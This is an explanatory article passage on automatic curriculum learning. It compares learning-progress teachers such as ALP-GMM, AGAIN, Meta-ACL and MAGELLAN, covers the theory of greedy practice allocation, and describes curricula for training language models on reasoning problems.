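On Parkour, ALP-GMM was the only teacher that did significantly better than random choice throughout training, though its lead over RIAC was well within the noise. All the teachers failed with the climber, and none averaged more than 1% of the test tracks. The climber's body was able to learn, because when Romac and colleagues restricted training to an easier part of the task space without deep water, random choice mastered more than 6% in half the training time, and the best run reached 30%. The teachers had not found the parts of the task space where the climber could learn. This is the case in the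 last row of the earlier table, where a teacher that relies on learning progress has no signal to use because the student has not yet made any.

The low Parkour scores are partly due to the test set, since 40 of the 100 test tracks for each body lay outside the range of the training tracks. The ranking also warrants caution, because the group that built the benchmark had also built ALP-GMM, and it tuned every teacher on the original Stump Tracks, where it had first tested ALP-GMM. It gave each teacher a fair trial of about 70 settings, but it had to write its own version of ADR because OpenAI had released no code. SPDL was at a disadvantage because its target was a bell-shaped distribution of tasks, while the test tracks covered the space evenly.

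*On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes CURROT, a teacher that improves on the related SPDL. It moves training towards the target tasks while using only tasks on which the student performs well enough. In the mostly impossible and mostly trivial task spaces, CURROT scored higher than all the teachers in the 2021 comparison, and its lead over ALP-GMM was statistically significant in one of the two. The table therefore shows how the teachers of 2020 compared, and doesn't include later ones such as CURROT. Researchers have since run comparisons in other environments, including on simulated four-legged robots in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (2026).

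### Reusing earlier training runs

All these teachers start with no knowledge of each new student. ALP-GMM needs many attempts to find out which tasks a student can learn, and it discards that knowledge when the run ends. In *Trying Again Instead of Trying Longer*, Portelas, Hofmann and Oudeyer (2020) had already proposed a way to keep it. Their method, AGAIN (ALP-GMM And Inferred progress Niches), trains a student with ALP-GMM for 10 million steps and saves every set of Gaussians that the teacher fits. It then removes the Gaussians with low ALP, resets the student and trains it again using the remaining Gaussians together with a version of ALP-GMM that explores less.

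In the best variant, the second run moves on to the next set of Gaussians when the student earns as much reward as it did the first time. With this variant, the short-legged walker mastered 19.0% of the test tracks, compared with 10.2% for a student that spent all 20 million steps with ALP-GMM. Training time was equal, since AGAIN's total includes the first run. A hand-made curriculum reached 20.1%. The gain was smaller for the default walker, which mastered 41.6% of the tracks with AGAIN and 38.6% with ALP-GMM.

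Surprisingly, starting again with a blank network worked at least as well as continuing with the trained one in every variant. For the short-legged walker, the best variant dropped to 11.4% without the reset. It is also surprising that the default walker's highest score, 44.3%, came from a variant that pooled all the saved Gaussians and ignored their order. For that student, which tracks it practised on seems to have mattered more than when it practised on them.

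In *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning*, Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020) extended the idea from one student to many. A Meta-ACL teacher uses the training records of earlier students to build a better curriculum for a new one. Their version of AGAIN first trains the new student with ALP-GMM for 2 million steps and tests it on 225 tasks. It then picks the earlier student that finished best among those with similar scores at the same stage, and reuses that student's curriculum alongside ALP-GMM.

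They tested AGAIN on an earlier, simpler Parkour, in which the student must pass through gates in a series of walls. Students were walkers or climbers with limbs of different lengths. AGAIN used records from 128 earlier students to teach 64 new ones, who mastered an average of 41% of the test tracks, against 31% with ALP-GMM. Matching new students to earlier ones by their scores also worked better than reusing the curriculum of a randomly chosen earlier student.

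The comparison gave ALP-GMM half a million extra steps to make up for AGAIN's tests, but it left out the training of the first 128 students, twice as many as the students that benefited. Meta-ACL therefore makes most sense when those earlier runs already exist, for example when engineers keep changing a robot's design and must retrain it each time.

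## Limits of learning progress and its use with language models

A teacher that always picks the task with the most learning progress is greedy, because it takes the largest immediate gain without planning ahead. Lopes and Oudeyer found in 2012 that this is the best policy for the strategic student when learning curves are concave.

### When the greedy choice is the best one

Suppose three sessions on low obstacles would add 30, 15 and 5 points to the walker's competence, and three sessions on medium obstacles would add 20, 12 and 6. Both learning curves are concave because the gains shrink with each session. A greedy teacher with only three sessions to give takes the gain of 30, then 20, then 15, for a total of 65.

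These are the three largest gains of the six, so no other schedule can exceed 65. The same argument works for any number of tasks. Because the gains on each task come in decreasing order, the largest remaining gain is always the next one on its task, and the teacher never has to take a smaller gain first to reach it.

*Optimal Practice Allocation Under Learning Saturation* (2026) proves a continuous version. Let x_i be the practice given to task i, f_i its learning curve and w_i its importance. If every curve is smooth, rising and strictly concave, exactly one division of practice is best, and there is a number λ such that

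w_i f_i′(x_i) = λ for every task that gets practice, and w_i f_i′(0) ≤ λ for every task that gets none.

If an extra hour of practice on one task would add more to the total than an extra hour on another, moving an hour to the first task would raise the total. Equally important tasks with identical learning curves should therefore get equal practice. Under these assumptions, a teacher can do better than uniform practice only when the tasks differ in importance or in their learning curves.

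The best choice also changes over time. According to *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents* (2014), which reviews the 2012 result, the student moves from simpler topics to more complex ones, and skips some topics if time is very short. The review also covers overlapping tasks, where practice on one leaves less to gain from another. With these diminishing returns, greedy choice is guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

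All this assumes that the teacher knows how much the student will gain from practising each task next. In practice, the teacher has to estimate these gains from the student's results, and they shrink as the student practises, so Lopes and Oudeyer used a multi-armed bandit algorithm that keeps exploring. In *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity and learning* (2016), Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes summarise the 2012 finding as "quasi-optimal for important classes of learner models". That is a fair description, but the result depends heavily on which class the learner belongs to.

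### A task that pays late

Suppose the teacher has four sessions. The student gains 5 points per session on task A. On task B, the student gains nothing for three sessions and then 90 points in the fourth.

| Schedule | Gain on A | Gain on B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (A four times) | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Two sessions each | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| B four times | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The greedy teacher gets less than a quarter of what was possible. A trial session on B would not help, because B would show zero progress, just as an impossible task would. Dividing the time evenly is even worse.

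A longer run makes the problem milder. If the teacher gives B a tenth of the sessions at random, B gets its fourth session after 40 sessions on average, which is a small part of a run of 1,000. This assumes that the student retains what it learned in the first three sessions, which a neural network may not. But the wait grows with the number of tasks. If a teacher spreads a 20% random share evenly over 256 tasks, each task gets its fourth random session after 5,120 sessions on average.

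Persisting with a task on which performance stays flat can also waste effort, as an experiment with people illustrates. In *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration*, Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues (2021) let 382 people choose among four families of cartoon monsters and guess which food each monster liked. In one family the answers were random. Participants who expected a test chose that family 37% of the time, compared with 23% for participants who could do as they pleased. The first group still ended up slightly more accurate overall, so its willingness to take on activities that looked hard may have made up for the wasted effort. The paper also notes that the best division of study time depends heavily on the shape of the learning curve, which learners do not know.

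One remedy is to give the teacher algorithm knowledge that it cannot get from results alone. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a tutoring program for children aged seven and eight that did this. A human teacher first sorted arithmetic exercises by type and level, so the program did not have to discover by chance that the harder ones were worth trying. The program then favoured the exercises on which each child was progressing fastest, and opened harder ones when progress on an easier type levelled off. In a study with 400 children from 11 schools, pupils reached higher levels with the program than with a sequence designed by an expert, and improved more between a pre-test and a post-test.

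### What the greedy rule leaves out

The calculations so far mostly treat each task as a separate curve. Pappalardo and colleagues drop this assumption and treat the whole curriculum as a sequence of decisions, each of which changes the student. The value of a training session on task m is then the sum of

- the importance of m times the immediate gain on m,
- the immediate gains and losses on all other tasks, weighted by their importance, and
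- the gains to expect from all later training, given how this session has changed the student.

A teacher that follows learning progress estimates only the gain on m. Pappalardo and colleagues show that this is enough if all tasks matter equally and training on one task neither immediately affects the others nor changes how much the student can gain from later training. Past progress must also predict present progress well enough for the teacher to rank the tasks correctly.

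These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for greedy choice to be optimal. Greedy choice is still the best policy with a concave curve, which breaks the condition on later training if that condition is taken literally, because each session lowers the gain from the next session on the same task. Task B breaks the same condition in the opposite direction, because its first three sessions are valuable only for making the fourth one productive.

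The condition that all tasks are equally important is the easiest to deal with. It holds for ALP-GMM, whose objective weights every track equally. When some tasks matter more than others, the teacher can multiply each task's learning progress by its importance.

Deep networks usually break the two conditions about side effects. Because all tasks share one set of weights, training on one task can help or harm the others. Training on one task also changes what the student can learn next. An agent that has never made a pickaxe will almost never get far enough to be rewarded for placing a furnace, but once it can make one, practicing with furnaces may start to improve its performance.

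Past progress is also an unreliable guide to future progress, even when measured without noise, because the student has changed since the measurement.

### 256 goals in Craftax

Pappalardo and colleagues tested how much the missing terms matter using Craftax, a game in which an agent explores a randomly generated world, gathers materials, makes tools and fights creatures. They wrote 256 goals, some achievable right away and others requiring a long chain of steps. The agent received a reward of one for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise, so the teacher got no early sign of progress from partial success.

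Their method keeps ALP and adds two kinds of judgment from a language model about how the goals are related. The language model makes these judgments once, before training, from written descriptions of the goals, the student and the training set-up.

The first is about usefulness. For pairs of goals, the language model estimates how much learning one would help with the other, either directly or by making later practice more productive. The teacher adds up these links, including indirect ones, over the goals the agent has not yet solved. It multiplies a goal's ALP by a score that combines the goal's own importance with this total, so progress on a minor goal counts for more if an important goal depends on it.

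The other is about readiness. For each goal, the language model names a few others that the agent should probably master first. The more often the agent succeeds at those, the more the teacher expects practice on the goal to help. If success at collecting 32 pieces of wood were the only evidence of readiness to try for 64, and the agent collected 32 in 60% of attempts, its readiness for 64 would be 0.6, even if it had never collected 64. The teacher chose a tenth of the practice goals this way, a tenth uniformly at random, and the rest by the adjusted ALP score.

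In one set of experiments, only a single target goal counted and the other 255 were there to help. After about 1.5 billion steps, these were the average success rates over five runs:

| Target | ALP alone | ALP with the language model's judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the dungeon | 2% | 44% |
| Hold 64 pieces of wood | 0% | 17% |
| Place a furnace | 0% | 79% |

On a fourth target, defeating a skeleton, the two methods finished with about the same success rate, though the method that used the judgments reached 50% earlier in every pair of runs. An agent that practised only the target finished with a success rate of zero on all four targets.

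The gaps are very large, but the setup put ALP at a disadvantage. Every goal except the target had an importance of zero, so ALP ignored progress on the other goals and chose among them uniformly. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that knowing which goals lead to the target helps, but much weaker evidence about how well learning progress would guide practice if the helper goals also had nonzero importance.

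Most of the benefit came from the judgments of usefulness. Without them, no method had any success with the wood or the furnace by the end of training. Judgments of readiness often made improvement come earlier, but adding them to the other judgments delayed it on the furnace, and they did not consistently raise the final score. Some of the benefit remained when Pappalardo and colleagues shuffled the goal labels on the usefulness links. In the successful runs for the dungeon and the furnace, the shuffled links happened to give high value to a real prerequisite, such as obtaining a wooden pickaxe. Results varied a lot from run to run, and with five runs per method, the percentages are rough.

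When all 256 goals counted equally, ALP without the language model beat both uniform sampling and a teacher that favoured intermediate difficulty, even though the student was a deep network that shared its weights across all the goals. Adding the language model's judgments sped up early learning slightly, but the final scores were similar, and about 94% of the goals achieved by either method were achieved by both.

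The judgments helped more when the agent could reuse what it had learned for one goal as a short routine inside another. With the judgments, its average success rate was then 31.3% and it had some success on 41.3% of the goals, compared with 25.5% and 31.6% with ALP alone. This fits the analysis, since knowing which skills support others should help an agent more when it can build directly on its earlier skills. The method still ignores harmful effects between tasks, so it does not try to predict forgetting.

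### MAGELLAN: predicting one's own success

A teacher can keep a separate record for each of 256 goals, but not for each of many thousands of goals written in words. For these goals, it also can't use ALP-GMM's nearest-neighbour comparison in its original form, because sentences have no ready-made measure of distance. Testing the student on every goal at regular intervals would be accurate but would take a great deal of computation. Grouping the goals by hand takes little computation during training, but it requires an expert and hides differences within each group.

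Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, a paper with Oudeyer as last author, had a language model learn to predict its own success instead. The student is Flan-T5, a language model with 248 million parameters, which acts in a text game and learns by reinforcement. A second copy of the same model, with its own adjustable weights, reads a goal and outputs the probability that the student will achieve it. After each batch of attempts, the program trains this predictor on recent goals and their outcomes. It also stores older versions of the predictor, and computes

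ALP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_earlier(g)|

where C(g) is the predicted probability of success on goal g. The teacher then picks goals in proportion to their ALP, apart from a random share that falls from 100% at the start to 20%.

The predictor places similar goals close together, so a success at growing one plant also raises the predicted chance of success at growing others, including goals the student has not yet tried. This gives the teacher an estimate of progress on every goal without extra test episodes. The estimate should also be less affected by the coin-toss problem seen in ALP-GMM, because the old and new versions of a well-trained predictor would both predict about a 50% chance of success on a coin toss.

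The game, Little-Zoo, has goals such as grasping an object or growing a plant, a herbivore or a carnivore. Each step depends on earlier ones, and a goal is impossible if something it needs is missing from the scene. For example, growing a lion is impossible without water, because the lion needs a herbivore, which needs a plant, which needs water. Of the 25,000 goals in the main experiment, 80% were impossible and only about 25 (0.1%) involved carnivores.

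Gaven and colleagues trained each student for 500,000 episodes and repeated every condition with eight random seeds. Of the three methods that did not use expert-made groups, only MAGELLAN reached 90% success in every category. The other two were uniform sampling and a version of ALP that kept a separate record for each goal. That version had little data on each goal, since 500,000 episodes over 25,000 goals is an average of 20 attempts per goal.

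A teacher with expert-made groups of goals learned faster than MAGELLAN, even though the two estimated competence about equally well. The difference came from how they explored at random. The expert had put all the impossible goals in one of five groups, and the teacher explored by picking a group at random, so only a fifth of its random choices were impossible goals. MAGELLAN picked individual goals at random, and four fifths of those were impossible. The grouped teacher's random choices also landed on a carnivore goal about 200 times as often as MAGELLAN's. The expert's grouping is a lot of help, and Gaven and colleagues say the grouped methods would fail completely if each group mixed possible and impossible goals. Still, the comparison suggests that better exploration could speed up MAGELLAN even without a better estimate of progress.

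On goals held back from training, MAGELLAN's predicted success rate was off by an average of 11 percentage points. The average error was 9 points for the expert groups and 53 for separate records, which had no information about new goals. MAGELLAN's error rose to 30 points for carnivores, the rarest and hardest category.

Gaven and colleagues also replaced all the goals partway through training. If the student was learning to grow carnivores at that point, MAGELLAN carried its estimates over to the new goals and did about as well as the expert groups. If the student was making no progress anywhere, all the estimates of progress were equally uninformative, and the student found something learnable sooner with the expert groups. MAGELLAN can therefore apply evidence of progress to related goals, but only after the student has made some progress.

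The paper warns against generalising its findings to real-world open-ended learning, because the experiments used small language models and tightly controlled test environments. This caution seems right, since Little-Zoo is deterministic, its categories follow common sense, and its designers built it to test this kind of generalisation.

### Curricula for reasoning

Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on mathematics and logic problems whose answers a program can check. The teacher chooses which problems the model practises. The model usually attempts each problem several times, so the teacher, unlike the walker's, can immediately estimate the model's current competence.

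*Self-Evolving Curriculum* (2025) treats each category of problem, such as a difficulty level, as an option in a multi-armed bandit. It selects categories using the absolute advantage, which is the gap between the reward an attempt earns and the reward the model was expected to earn. The size of this gap partly determines how much the attempt changes the model. Compared with presenting problems in random order, the method improved reasoning in planning, inductive puzzles and mathematics, including on problems harder than those in training.

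The signal looks like ALP, since both take an absolute value and both stand in for how much the model is learning. But the two behave differently. If an answer earns 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and the model is right with probability p, the average absolute advantage is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p).

This is the same formula that described ALP-GMM's response to pure noise, and it peaks at a success rate of 50%. Some training methods also divide the advantage by the spread of the rewards, which flattens the curve but does not move the peak. With right-or-wrong rewards, the method therefore favours intermediate difficulty. A category on which the model was stuck at 50% would keep its high priority, so the method resembles Oudeyer's learning progress mostly in its purpose.

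*Actor-Curator* (2026) comes closer. It trains a second network, the curator, to select problems from a large bank by estimating how much training on each one improves the language model. The method did better than uniform sampling and other curricula on several reasoning benchmarks. If the estimate were exact, a problem on which the model had stopped improving would lose its priority whatever its success rate, as it would under learning progress. The curator also learns from problems across the bank, much as MAGELLAN's predictor learns across goals, so it does not need a long record for each problem.
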